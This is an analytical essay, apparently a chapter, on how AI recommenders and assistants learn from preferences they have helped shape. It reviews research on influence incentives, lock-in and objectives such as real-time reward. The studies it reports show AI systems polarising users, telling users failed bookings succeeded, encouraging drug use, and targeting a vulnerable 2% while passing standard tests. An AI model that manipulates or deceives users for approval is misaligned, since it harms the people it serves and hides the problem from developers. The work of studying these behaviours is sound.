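One simple rule is for the assistant to recommend whatever Ana has chosen most often. If it starts by recommending shifts, she works on 82.5% of weekends, so it keeps recommending shifts indefinitely. If it starts by recommending rest, she works on 7.5% of weekends, so it keeps recommending rest. Ana is the same person in both cases, but her apparent preference depends entirely on the first recommendation, which may have been arbitrary.

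Suppose instead that the assistant recommends shifts as often as Ana took them in the previous round. Her new rate is then 0.75 times the old one, plus 0.075. If the assistant starts by always recommending shifts, she works on 82.5% of weekends, then 69.4%, then 59.5%, and the rate eventually approaches 30%, which is what she would choose on her own. The assistant is still learning from choices it influenced, but it ends up with the right answer because a quarter of Ana's choices in every round come from her own taste, while the advice only repeats the previous round's rate. Any starting rate would persist only if she followed every recommendation.

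The result changes if the rule stays the same but her taste can move, so that the rate at which she would work if left alone moves a tenth of the way towards the recommendation rate in each round. The one-tenth figure is invented, but a change of this kind is plausible. Kanwal and Tran review research showing that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak or uncertain. The table shows what happens if the assistant starts by always recommending shifts.

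| Round | Shifts taken if her taste is fixed | Shifts taken if her taste moves | Shifts she would then take alone if her taste moves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 82.5% | 82.5% | 37.0% |
| 2 | 69.4% | 71.1% | 41.6% |
| 5 | 46.6% | 55.8% | 47.7% |
| 10 | 33.9% | 50.7% | 49.7% |
| Long run | 30% | 50% | 50% |

If her taste changes over time, her behaviour and her taste both settle at 50%. In general, they settle at two sevenths of the assistant's initial recommendation rate plus five sevenths of her original taste. If the assistant had started by never recommending shifts, both would have settled at about 21%.

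Randomising the assistant's recommendations with a coin flip at this point would not reveal that Ana's taste for work had changed. She would work on 87.5% of weekends when the assistant recommended a shift and on 12.5% when it recommended rest, and the same calculation as before would give a 75% rate of following advice and a 50% taste for work. Both figures correctly describe Ana as she is now. Logging and randomising separate out the assistant's current influence, but the 50% still includes its past influence. Finding the original 30% would require evidence from before she had the assistant.

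This example assumes that nothing pulls Ana's taste back to where it began. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) assumes the opposite. In its model, a user who always clicks on recommendations drifts towards them, but a user who gradually clicks less drifts back to an innate opinion. Real people probably feel such a pull for some values and not for others.

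Even when people's opinions stay anchored to their original ones, how the system starts can still matter while it is running. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2018) models someone who reads news articles for and against a policy. After each article, the reader's opinion, on a scale from −1 to +1, becomes a weighted average of their original opinion, their current opinion and the article's position. The recommender mostly shows whichever side has attracted the higher share of clicks. With one of the paper's sets of parameters, a reader who starts mildly in favour, at 0.3, ends up on average at either 0.6 or −0.3, depending largely on chance early on. Showing more articles at random reduces the distortion, but it also reduces clicks, so a company that earns money from clicks loses revenue by doing it.

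Qiu and colleagues derive a threshold above which such a loop harms a whole population. In their model, many people privately gather evidence about some quantity and tell a language model what they believe. The model pools their beliefs and reports the result, which each person treats as independent evidence even though it already contains their own opinion. The outcome depends on the product of three numbers: the number of people, the weight the AI gives each person's belief, and the weight each person gives the AI's. If the product is at most 1, the private evidence outweighs the feedback and everyone converges on the truth. If it is above 1, they become confident in a false answer. With 100 people, the product exceeds 1 if both weights exceed 0.1, although people may trust a source less when it pools more opinions.

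Real conversations with GPT models gave mixed support. Qiu and colleagues found lasting drops in the diversity of what users wrote after the release of some new versions, but increases in other cases. Their model also assumes that a true answer exists. For Ana's weekends, that would have to be something like her original 30%, which may not be the right answer to recover once her taste has changed.

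### Why accurate predictions prove little

Once Ana has settled into working 50% of the time, an assistant that predicts this is right. If it had started by recommending rest, she would have settled at 21%, and a prediction of 21% would have been just as accurate. A good fit between predicted and actual behaviour therefore doesn't show that the inferred values describe what Ana wanted before the AI influenced her.

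*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) reviews research on predictions that influence what they predict. It calls a model stable if the model is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. Retraining on new data gives no reason to change such a model, even if a different one would have been more accurate after its own deployment. The review compares this to an echo chamber. Stable predictions also exist under broad conditions. Economists showed in the 1950s that if an outcome depends continuously on a published forecast, at least one forecast will come true after publication.

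Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to predict well: learning, which fits the model to people as they are, and steering, which moves people towards behaviour that the model predicts better. We can't tell from a low error rate alone how much each contributed. Their basic framework assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same data. That assumption suits current assistance, but it fails if a year of advice has changed how Ana will respond to the next piece of advice. Researchers have extended the framework in several ways to relax such assumptions.

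*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a starker example from medicine. A hypothetical hospital wants to give fewer dying cancer patients radiotherapy, so it reserves the treatment for those whom a model expects to live longest. These are the patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients who would have benefited. They die sooner, and the model becomes better at distinguishing who will survive.

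A model's accuracy can also fall because its predictions helped. If doctors give effective treatment to everyone with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of those patients will have one, and the predictions will look less accurate. van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, for a simple setting, that if a model's probabilities match the outcomes both before and after doctors start using it, then using it changed nothing. A hospital can still compare survival rates, but Ana's learner has no such separate measure if it evaluates itself by her choices or her satisfaction, because the assistant has already influenced both.

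The text-labelling experiment by Schroeder and colleagues shows this problem in real data. Crowd workers marked which themes appeared in each of 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about Covid and vaccination. GPT-4's labels agreed poorly with those of people working alone, with an average F1 score of 0.47 (F1 measures agreement on a scale from 0 to 1). The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.79 when compared with those of people who had seen its suggestions.

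The apparent values of the people in the conversations changed as well. Workers without suggestions found "basing decisions on data" in 4 excerpts, making it the least common personal motive for vaccination. Workers with GPT-4's suggestions found it in 19, which tied it for second. They also felt they understood the community's concerns better. An analyst with only the assisted labels would have seen a more accurate model, more confident workers and a community that cared a good deal about data.

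Testing the learner on unseen data doesn't solve this if an AI influenced that data too. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) points out that such tests favour recommenders that resemble the one people were using when the data was collected. By the same logic, a learner that correctly inferred Ana's original taste for work but didn't model the advice when predicting her behaviour would score worse than one that mistook 82.5% for her taste.

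Asking Ana what she likes may not work, because she may not know. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) models consumers who have fixed tastes but discover them only through experience, while a company decides which products they try together. If two products always come together, consumers can't tell which one they enjoyed. Repeating the most popular combinations slows discovery, and breaking up familiar ones speeds it up. Similarly, if Ana's assistant only frees up weekends when her friends are working, she might conclude that she doesn't like free weekends, when she only dislikes spending them alone.

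### When the words change their meaning

The examples so far assume that "taking a shift" always means the same thing. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues that AI also changes what the words for our values mean. The argument builds on the frame problem, a puzzle from early AI research about how a system can work out what an action changes and what it leaves the same. The philosopher Daniel Dennett broadened the problem to how a system can tell what is relevant to its task. Spizzirri's extended frame problem is that any fixed description of human values will fit poorly in situations that the AI itself creates, because nobody could have known in advance what would matter in them.

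Suppose developers train an AI to be transparent, meaning that it should explain its reasoning clearly. Later it becomes able to write clear, convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answers. "Transparency" could now mean clarity or faithfulness, and the original training data doesn't settle which, because nobody had needed to choose between them. Spizzirri's other example is consent. An assistant learns to ask for approval before important actions, and after months of friendly conversation its users approve things they would once have refused. Their approval is still explicit, but it may no longer be the unmanipulated choice that made it worth asking for.

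Spizzirri distinguishes this from distribution shift, in which an AI is used on a different mix of cases from those it was trained on. Developers can often correct for that by collecting more data. If the concepts themselves have changed, Spizzirri argues, more data won't be enough, because people will still express their preferences in the old vocabulary. Regular retraining helps, but it only replaces one fixed picture of people's values with a newer one.

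The examples show that old data can leave new questions open, but they are less convincing as evidence that new data can't answer those questions. Spizzirri explains the two meanings of transparency in a few sentences, and a developer could do the same for raters and ask which one they care about. People have had to revise their concepts for new technology before, as they did with privacy after cameras arrived.

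The problem is harder when people don't notice the change. Ana might always have said that she likes to make her own decisions. She used to mean that she looked at her bills and her calendar and thought it over. After a year with the assistant, she might mean that she has the final say on its recommendations. Because she still describes the value in the same words, a learner that relies on what she says would miss the change.

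### Does the circularity matter if all values come from somewhere?

One reply, which extends Hayek's defence of learned wants, is that if people learn nearly everything they want from their surroundings, an AI that influences some of those wants is not unusual. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) models individual preferences as mostly the product of social influences. Kanwal and Tran add that tools and media help form what people want by directing their attention. Even measuring a preference can change it. For example, people judge a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, though the probabilities are the same. On this view, even Ana's 30% was not a pure measure of her values.

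The reply is right that a loop is not a defect in itself. Parents who play music at home may notice that their child enjoys it, pay for lessons, and see the enjoyment grow. Like Ana's assistant, they are learning from a preference they helped create, but most of us wouldn't say they are wrong about what their child loves.

But it doesn't excuse every error. When the assistant recommended whatever Ana had chosen most, her taste stayed at 30% throughout, so a learner that concluded she prefers work was mistaken. We can say so without a theory of which influences are good. When her taste does move to 50%, the learner would be wrong to report that she had always wanted to work half her weekends, but right that she wants to now. To say that something has gone wrong with Ana herself, we need a further argument about why 50% is worse than 30%, or why the way she got there was objectionable.

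The mathematics alone can't show whether an AI's influence is desirable. Carroll and colleagues describe an AI that turns a man into a conspiracy theorist, who then approves of seeing more conspiracy theories. They note that a different story with the same formal structure can make the influence seem desirable. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) accept that repeatedly choosing something doesn't prove a fixed, independent preference for it, but they deny that every change in a user is a harm, since advice is often meant to change people. Anyone who alleges harm has to say what the bad outcome is and show that AI use contributed to it.

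*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) suggests one possible standard. It contrasts satisfying a preference that an AI induced with satisfying a commitment that the person formed with good information, endorses on reflection and can still revise. By that standard, Ana's 50% might be fine if she understands how she came to it and could still change her mind. An AI that treated the 50% as a fixed target could take away her ability to change it, by arranging her life around the shifts she wanted when it measured her.

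## Why would a value-learning AI be rewarded for changing the person?

When Ana's taste for weekend work moved from 30% to 50%, her assistant was only repeating her past choices back to her, and nobody had trained it to change her. If a developer instead trained the assistant to get high ratings from her, it could score better by making her easier to please.

In another invented example, Ana rates each week out of 10, and the assistant can get her weeks to a 6 at best with her present tastes. If she saw herself as someone who works every weekend, she would rate her weeks 8, because extra shifts are easier to arrange than free time with busy friends. Changing her takes ten weeks of pressure, each of which she rates 4. Over *H* weeks (at least ten), changing her earns 40 + 8(*H* − 10) points, and leaving her alone earns 6*H*. The totals are equal at 20 weeks, and changing her earns more after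 that. Over a year it earns 376 points, compared with 312 for leaving her alone, so a developer who trains the assistant to maximize her satisfaction over the year is rewarding it for changing her.

### A model of people who change their minds

Reinforcement learning usually describes the world as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities that each action will lead from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. The system searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score. Because an MDP has only one reward function, it has no obvious way to represent a person who comes to judge the same outcome differently.

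Carroll and colleagues model such a person with a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP. They add a variable θ (theta) for the human's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects how the person judges outcomes, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, Rθ(*s*, *a*, *s′*), which scores taking action *a* in state *s* and ending up in state *s′*. The transition rule, T(*s′*, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*), gives the probability that an action changes the world from *s* to *s′* and the person from θ to θ′. One recommendation can therefore put Ana at work on Saturday and also make her more anxious about money. Her reward functions before and after that change can give the same Saturday different scores. A programmer could include θ in the ordinary state and get a standard MDP, but would still have to decide which reward function's scores to count.

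Carroll and colleagues define θ, a person's reward function, as whatever the best available learning method would output for that person at that moment. The definition is broad because such methods don't cleanly separate lasting preferences from tiredness, hunger or false beliefs. An AI can therefore change θ by frightening or misinforming someone, as well as by changing what they value.

To say that an AI changed someone, we need a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction policy, under which the AI does nothing at every step and the person's reward function changes only as it would have anyway. A policy influences the person if its probability distribution over the sequence of reward functions θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on differs from the one under inaction. An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy influences the person. If even one optimal policy does not, there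 is no influence incentive in this sense, although training might still settle on a policy that influences them.

### How converting Bob pays off

Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, the man who becomes a conspiracy theorist. At each step, the AI can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob wants the AI never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, but once he is one, he wants the AI to always show them. No policy is best by both standards, which they call normative ambiguity.

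A developer has to choose an objective anyway. One option is real-time reward, which counts each step as the person scores it at that moment:

Rθ₀(*s*₀, *a*₀, *s*₁) + Rθ₁(*s*₁, *a*₁, *s*₂) + Rθ₂(*s*₂, *a*₂, *s*₃) + …

The system adds up its score over *H* steps, where *H* is called the planning horizon. The objective sounds reasonable, since the person living through a moment seems well placed to judge it. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning already use a similar objective. Their reward is usually engagement, such as clicks, and each click comes from the user as they are at the time.

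The first time the AI shows Bob conspiracy theories, he is still his natural self, and the step scores −100. Every later showing scores +100. If doing nothing scores 0, which fits the threshold that Carroll and colleagues report, always showing them over *H* steps scores −100 + 100(*H* − 1), or 100(*H* − 2). This is worse than doing nothing for one step, equal for two, and better for any longer horizon. Over ten steps, converting Bob scores 800 points more than leaving him alone.

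If the numbers are right, Bob's conversion gives him one bad experience followed by many good ones. Carroll and colleagues argue that calling this a gain for Bob assumes that a point from the converted Bob is worth as much as a point from the original. If we let the original Bob strengthen his objection in proportion to the length of the plan, the converted Bob could raise his scores in response, and the escalation would never end.

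They also construct a case where influence is harder to defend. In their original cognitive state, a person scores inaction 5 and influence 0. Once influenced, they score inaction 25 and influence 20. In both states, the person would rather the AI did nothing. Yet under real-time reward, the AI does best by influencing them at every step except the last, because influence earns 20 points from the influenced person while inaction earns only 5 from the original. Something like this could happen if flattery made a user more generous with every rating.

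Carroll and colleagues give a more benign example with the same structure. Diana doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her when she is tired, but she is glad of it once she has energy. Real-time reward favours nudging her for the same reason it favours converting Bob.

### When influence pays in the long run

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result in their Theorem 1. It applies to a person with two possible reward functions in a finite world where actions have predictable results. The AI can switch the person from the original reward function to the other by taking a particular action in a state it can reach, and the person can't switch back. If the AI can get a higher long-run average score from the changed person than it could ever get without changing them, then over a long enough horizon, every optimal policy under real-time reward will change the person.

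The proof compares a one-time loss with a recurring gain. Reaching the right state and taking the influencing action may lose a lot of reward, but only once, while the higher average adds to the total at every later step. In Ana's example, the ten weeks of pressure lost 20 points and the change gained 2 points a week. If the loss were 200 points, the gain would still make up for it within a hundred weeks of the change. Making people harder to change therefore postpones the incentive but doesn't remove it, as long as they can still be changed.

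The theorem's conditions are restrictive. Real people can change back, and nobody reacts to advice with complete predictability. Even Bob doesn't meet the conditions, since he returns to normal when the AI stops, although the calculation gives the same result for him. The theorem also doesn't give a general figure for how long the horizon must be. If changing a person means giving up a lot of reward and makes them only slightly easier to please afterwards, the horizon might have to be longer than any company plans for.

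### Why shorter planning doesn't solve it

An obvious remedy is to shorten the system's planning horizon, which helps in two ways. First, it prevents the system from learning some kinds of influence. If changing Ana's mind about money takes twenty conversations, a system trained on one conversation at a time can't discover the whole plan. Second, it leaves less time for the reward from influence to exceed what the AI gives up to exert it. The AI can convert Bob in one step, but this earns more total reward than leaving him alone only from the third step.

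But a system with a short horizon can also miss the losses that come from influencing people, as Carroll and colleagues show with an example about clickbait. A clickbait headline gets more engagement than ordinary news at first, but it leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, and engagement then falls. A system with a horizon of one step counts only the immediate gain, so it picks clickbait for any user who still trusts its recommendations. It changes the user even though this reduces later engagement. A system with a longer horizon also counts the later loss, so ordinary news becomes the better choice, except at the very end of a plan, when there is no later engagement to lose. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

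A recommender with a longer horizon might discover strategies that a short-sighted one couldn't, such as getting users addicted. In one of Carroll and colleagues' constructed cases, influencing the person loses 10 points a step for two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, while doing nothing always earns 1. The system can't influence the person within one step. Influence is possible but not optimal at horizons of 2 to 5 steps, optimal from 6 to 15, and not optimal from 16 onwards. A developer couldn't choose a safe horizon here without already knowing how the person responds.

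### Systems that are less short-sighted than they look

An AI may not optimise over the horizon its developers choose. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied algorithms that change their own future inputs. A recommender does this when it steers users towards clicks it can predict. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if a behaviour would raise the score, and revealed if the learning algorithm would tend to learn that behaviour with enough training. Otherwise the incentive is hidden, and a developer may never notice it.

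In one very simple test of this, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by one point at the next step. The researchers set the agent to maximise only its current reward, so it should learn not to cooperate, and with ordinary training it almost always learned not to. They then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies from the best-scoring fifth. Many agents now learned to cooperate. Each one still trained on immediate reward, but the replacement step favoured agents that happened to have cooperated earlier, because this had raised their later rewards.

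Some agents cooperated even when replacements came after every step, so a long view in the outer process wasn't the only cause. Krueger and colleagues think the algorithm picked up a correlation between cooperating and enjoying the benefit of earlier cooperation, since an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment ago. In line with this, an agent trained by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, kept cooperating in three of five runs without population-based training.

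The researchers also simulated a news recommender. Seeing a topic in the top position made users more interested in it, and users who didn't like what they saw came back less often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that less accurate ones couldn't exploit these effects on users.

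As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that any investment one learner made would benefit another. This context swapping mostly worked in the simple tests but failed in the news recommender.

Companies do something similar to population-based training when they try several versions of a product and keep the one with the best retention. Suppose Ana's developer trains every version of her assistant on single conversations, then keeps the version whose users are most likely to still subscribe six months later. The selection could favour a version that makes people more dependent on it, even if nobody planned that, because the selection has a six-month horizon and the training doesn't.

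### A recommender that polarises its users first

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) tested a recommender that openly optimises over a longer period. It made 30 recommendations to a simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and was rewarded for clicks. The "strong left" user initially clicked on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. In the simulation, seeing posts from the opposing side made users more likely to click on posts from their own, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this effect on studies in which exposure to opposing views polarised social media users, and they acknowledge that they greatly simplified it.

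The recommender, trained by Q-learning, learned a three-stage strategy. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it tested which side the user was on. In the second quarter, it mostly showed posts from the opposing side, which the user seldom clicked. In the second half, it showed the now more partisan user posts from their own side. It used this strategy on both left-wing and right-wing users, including new users not seen in training. With centrists, whom it had no effective way to polarise, it mostly followed their existing tastes. The second stage is the strongest evidence that changing users was rewarded, since the recommender lost clicks there and recovered them only because the user had changed.

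A much cruder policy did about as well. It chose at random for the first ten recommendations and then stuck with whichever source had earned the most clicks per post. So the manipulation gained the recommender little, but the recommender kept converging on it when the researchers repeated the training. Kasirzadeh and Evans see this as a further reason for concern. The cruder policy's result also suggests that a developer who knows about the problem might be able to avoid it with little loss in performance, at least in an environment this simple.

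### Checking for changes before release

Ideally, a company would find out how a recommender affects people before releasing it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to do this and tested it on simulated users whose preferences followed a published model of preference change. A recommender trained for long-term engagement drove these users' preferences towards a single point, and a short-sighted one did so to a lesser degree. Users who saw randomly chosen content kept a wider spread of preferences and drifted in the opposite direction.

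The researchers trained a model on users' past choices to predict how their preferences would change under a new recommender. In the simulation, its predictions were almost as good as those of a method that knew the true rules. They then compared the predicted changes with "safe shifts", which are changes that the designers are willing to trust. Their main candidate for safe shifts was how preferences would change if users saw random content, which approximates having no recommender.

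The comparison uses the items each user chooses. If *x* describes an item, *u* the preferences the user has under the recommender, and *u*(safe) the preferences they would have had under a safe shift, the penalty is the average of *x*·*u* − *x*·*u*(safe), added up over time. Each product is the item's value to someone with those preferences. The penalty is near zero if the recommender shows people things they would have liked anyway, and large if they like them only because it changed their preferences.

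By the 2022 study's measure, the long-term recommender did 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which did 40% worse than a recommender trained with the penalty. The second gap is less impressive because the penalized recommender was trained to do well on this kind of measure, though it still generated engagement. The penalty also discourages good changes that the designers didn't think to list. For example, it would count against a recommender that led someone to love jazz if they would never have discovered it from random songs. Choosing a better baseline is part of the wider problem of finding an objective that lets people's values change without rewarding manipulation.

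### Chatbots trained on a thumbs up

Language models can influence people in more ways than a recommender can, because they write the content themselves. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on feedback from simulated users. Other language models played these users and gave the chatbot's answers a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After training the chatbot on these ratings, the researchers collected new conversations with the updated version and repeated the process.

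They used four kinds of conversation. In the first, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded it for supporting them. In the second, users asked for help with a booking, but the tool failed and they didn't see the error. In the third, users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, and in the fourth, they asked questions that revealed their political views.

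Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot encouraged users to take drugs, told them that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the risks of harmful choices, and agreed with extreme political opinions. Other models with up to 27 billion parameters behaved the same way.

These behaviours all earn approval, but most don't involve changing what a person values. The false booking confirmation changes a belief, and the political answers cater to views the user already has. The undecided users are closest to Ana's case. The chatbot persuaded more of them to take the harmful action, and the simulation gave those who took it a good experience, after which they rated the rest of the conversation more highly. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic. Their study is better evidence that training teaches models to exploit ratings than that it teaches them to change people's values.

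The chatbot could also learn to exploit only vulnerable people. In one version of the therapy conversations, only 2% of users gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage that 2% and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It identified them from background details, such as a hint that they depended heavily on their therapist, and other cues worked too. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this chatbot and the original model. A developer who checks how the chatbot treats an average user would miss the problem.

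Two attempted fixes only partly worked. Mixing in safety examples, even as three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy conversations, though it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data with another language model often helped more. But in the booking conversations, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and started talking users out of making them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

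These results all came from conversations of one or two turns. When Williams and colleagues tried optimising over up to ten turns, training became unstable and the harm did not increase significantly. The experiments are therefore evidence about what an assistant might do to get Ana's approval today, but much weaker evidence about whether it could learn to change her over a year.

### Can a system change people without intending to?

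An AI has an incentive to change people if the policies that score best on its objective change them, which depends on the objective and on how people respond. It has the capability if it can find such a policy and carry it out. Intent further requires that the system represents the change in the person and pursues it as a goal. People often fail to distinguish incentive, capability and intent when they call an AI manipulative.

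The polarising recommender shows that a system can polarise users without anything much like intent. It tracked how many posts it had shown from each source and how many the user had clicked. These counts carried information about the user's opinions, but no variable represented the opinions themselves. Kasirzadeh and Evans accordingly define manipulation by comparing policies, which requires no claim about the recommender's goals. A recommender exploits user tampering if it sometimes recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend from the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences.

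The link to intent is weaker still with clickbait, because the user's disillusionment doesn't increase the system's reward. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues deliberately count such side effects as influence incentives. They point out that even a system rewarded only for behaving as randomly as possible could have an influence incentive, if random behaviour happened to change people. Earlier researchers mostly used "incentive" more narrowly, for cases in which changing the person is a means to a higher score. Of these two examples, only Bob's conversion meets the narrower definition. A developer could try to prevent it by keeping the system from learning that a converted Bob gives higher scores. That wouldn't help with clickbait, because the system is rewarded before the user has changed.

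Williams and colleagues looked for signs of intent by letting a trained therapy chatbot write private reasoning before it answered. The chatbot nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it was quite often willing to manipulate or deceive users, supposedly for their own benefit. Openly harmful motives were rare. This resembles intent, but a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect the process that produces its answer. The training hadn't included such reasoning, and they suggest that the chatbot had become skilled at justifying whatever had earned high ratings. It also defended its harmful answers when they questioned it afterwards, so a developer can't rule out manipulation by asking the model.

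### Did the researchers build users who were easy to change?

A fair objection is that these experiments assume much of what they seem to show. Krueger and colleagues state that they designed their simulated users to change. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the rule that opposing posts polarise people, and Williams and colleagues instructed language models to play users who reward bad advice. These experiments therefore don't show how easily real people change, or whether an AI would gain reward by changing them.

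The researchers can reply that they were testing whether ordinary training, given people who can be changed, would discover this without anyone pointing it out. The answer wasn't obvious beforehand. In Krueger and colleagues' tests, simple algorithms mostly didn't discover it. Williams and colleagues started with a model that almost always behaved well in most of their conversations, so training had to find the harmful answers through random variation. Experiments on real people are needed to settle how easily people change, and those on X's feed and on biased writing assistants found modest effects. Williams and colleagues add that a small vulnerable minority is enough for training to produce harmful answers, so the simulated users don't have to be typical.

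I find no need for simulation to establish the short-term incentive, since real ratings already contain it.

The evidence that an AI can be rewarded for changing a person comes from human feedback. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught language models to convince people that wrong answers were right. In ordinary use, Claude's users gave conversations with disempowerment potential a higher than average share of thumbs up.

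The long-term incentive is harder to establish. A simulated user responds to the same treatment in the same way every time, and the algorithm can train on as many simulated users as it needs. Ana's assistant would have to learn from a few noisy ratings that something it said in March made her easier to please in September, even though she also changed managers and paid off her car in between. A company with millions of users could detect much smaller effects. It could also select for them without detecting them, by keeping the versions of the assistant with the best retention. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training over long horizons improve.

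To test this directly, researchers would have to repeatedly retrain an assistant on real people and see whether it learns to manipulate them. Williams and colleagues note that this would be costly and ethically doubtful. A company could get some evidence from the choices it already makes between versions of an assistant. It could ask users the same questions about their priorities before and after they try a version, and check whether the versions it keeps change the answers more than the versions it drops.

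## Can an objective avoid both manipulating people and freezing their values?

Real-time reward favours converting Bob because the converted Bob scores everything that happens afterwards. An obvious fix is to take the scores from another version of Bob, such as Bob as he was at the start or as he would have become without the AI. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, including real-time reward, and concluded that each one either encourages influence people may not want or makes the AI so cautious that it often does nothing. The table lists the other seven.

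| Objective | How it scores a plan | Why it appeals | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final reward | The person's reward function at the end scores every step | People often judge better in hindsight | The AI can choose who looks back |
| Initial reward | The person's reward function at the start scores every step | Changing the person seems pointless | Lock-in, and it can still change people |
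| Natural-shifts reward | The reward functions the person would probably have had under inaction score each step | It allows for growth that would happen anyway | It gives up on helping people grow further, and can still change them |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, but only for plans that leave the person's reward functions on the course they would take under inaction | It rules out influence | Often only inaction qualifies |
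| Myopic reward | The person's present reward function scores the next step only | The AI can't invest in changing someone | It still favours clickbait, and the AI plans less well |
| Privileged reward | One reward function, which the designers consider correct, scores every step | It serves the person's best self | Someone has to choose that self, and it can still change people |
| ParetoUD | A plan passes only if every reachable reward function scores it at least as high as inaction | No version of the person loses | Often only inaction passes |

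Final reward is the easiest to reject. It makes converting Bob worthwhile from the first step instead of the third, because the converted Bob also approves of his conversion. Carroll and colleagues loosely compare this to standard RLHF, in which a rater reads a whole answer before judging it. If flattery or an air of authority wins the rater over during the reading, the answer has already influenced the person scoring it.

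A system trained with myopic reward can still behave far-sightedly. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose each video by the total watch time it was likely to lead to over the whole session. Such a system makes one choice at a time, but it is repeatedly retrained on the results of its earlier choices. Carroll and colleagues show that, under idealised conditions, this retraining eventually produces the same behaviour as planning for the whole session. Real platforms don't fully meet those conditions, because users change and other filters reorder the results.

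### Lock-in

Initial reward works well for Bob if he starts in his natural state, because in that state he never wants to see conspiracy theories. Suppose instead that he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI starts. If the AI did nothing, he would return to his natural state at the next step. But initial reward scores every step by his starting preferences, so the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories forever. If he recovers by chance, the AI converts him again, and his objections don't count. This is lock-in, and it counts as influence under the definition that Carroll and colleagues use. Bob's reward function may never change, but it would have changed if the AI had done nothing.

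An AI may have to intervene to lock in a person's values. Carroll and colleagues describe a player in the cooking game Overcooked who at first enjoys only delivering finished plates, but who comes to enjoy any job more by doing it. A robot partner that maximises the player's initial reward has a reason to block the player from putting onions in a pot, even though the onions would help their score, because the player might come to enjoy that job.

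Measuring people's values again doesn't necessarily solve this. If a developer updated its model of Ana's values every January, she would report tastes that last year's assistant had helped preserve.

### The writer's curse

An AI that serves someone's initial values can still have a reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues show this with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could get him to. Acting on this ambition changes his values, and once he is a poet, he dislikes the life and scores it −10 at every step. By his initial values, though, a poet's life scores highly, so an AI that maximises his initial reward pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

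In another example, a man drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always drinks one less than he aims for. The AI can get him to drink two by making him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three. His original self scores that outcome 0, up from −1, but his anxious self scores it −5.

Several other objectives also fail in Derek's case. Left alone, he would stay ambitious, so optimizing natural-shifts reward also makes him a poet. Privileged reward does the same if the designers decide that his ambitious self has the right values. Final reward makes him a poet for every step but the last and then lets him quit, so that he becomes ambitious again and approves of the years he hated.

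Carroll and colleagues think becoming a poet is bad for Derek, but they acknowledge that this is a value judgment. He did want it even if it made him unhappy, and a friend who pushed him to write might be a good friend. The friend is harder to defend if Derek has been miserable for ten years and the friend still won't let him stop.

A developer could update the scorer at every step, so that the AI always judges the rest of its plan by Derek's current values. Carroll and colleagues work out that this AI would keep Bob a conspiracy theorist, but leave him alone if he recovered. It would push Derek into poetry and stop once he hated it, but stopping would bring his ambition back, and the AI would push him into poetry again.

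### Acting only when no version of the person objects

Under constrained real-time reward, an AI would leave Derek alone, but in most of the examples inaction is the only policy the objective allows. It would also rule out good tutors and therapists, since people go to them to change.

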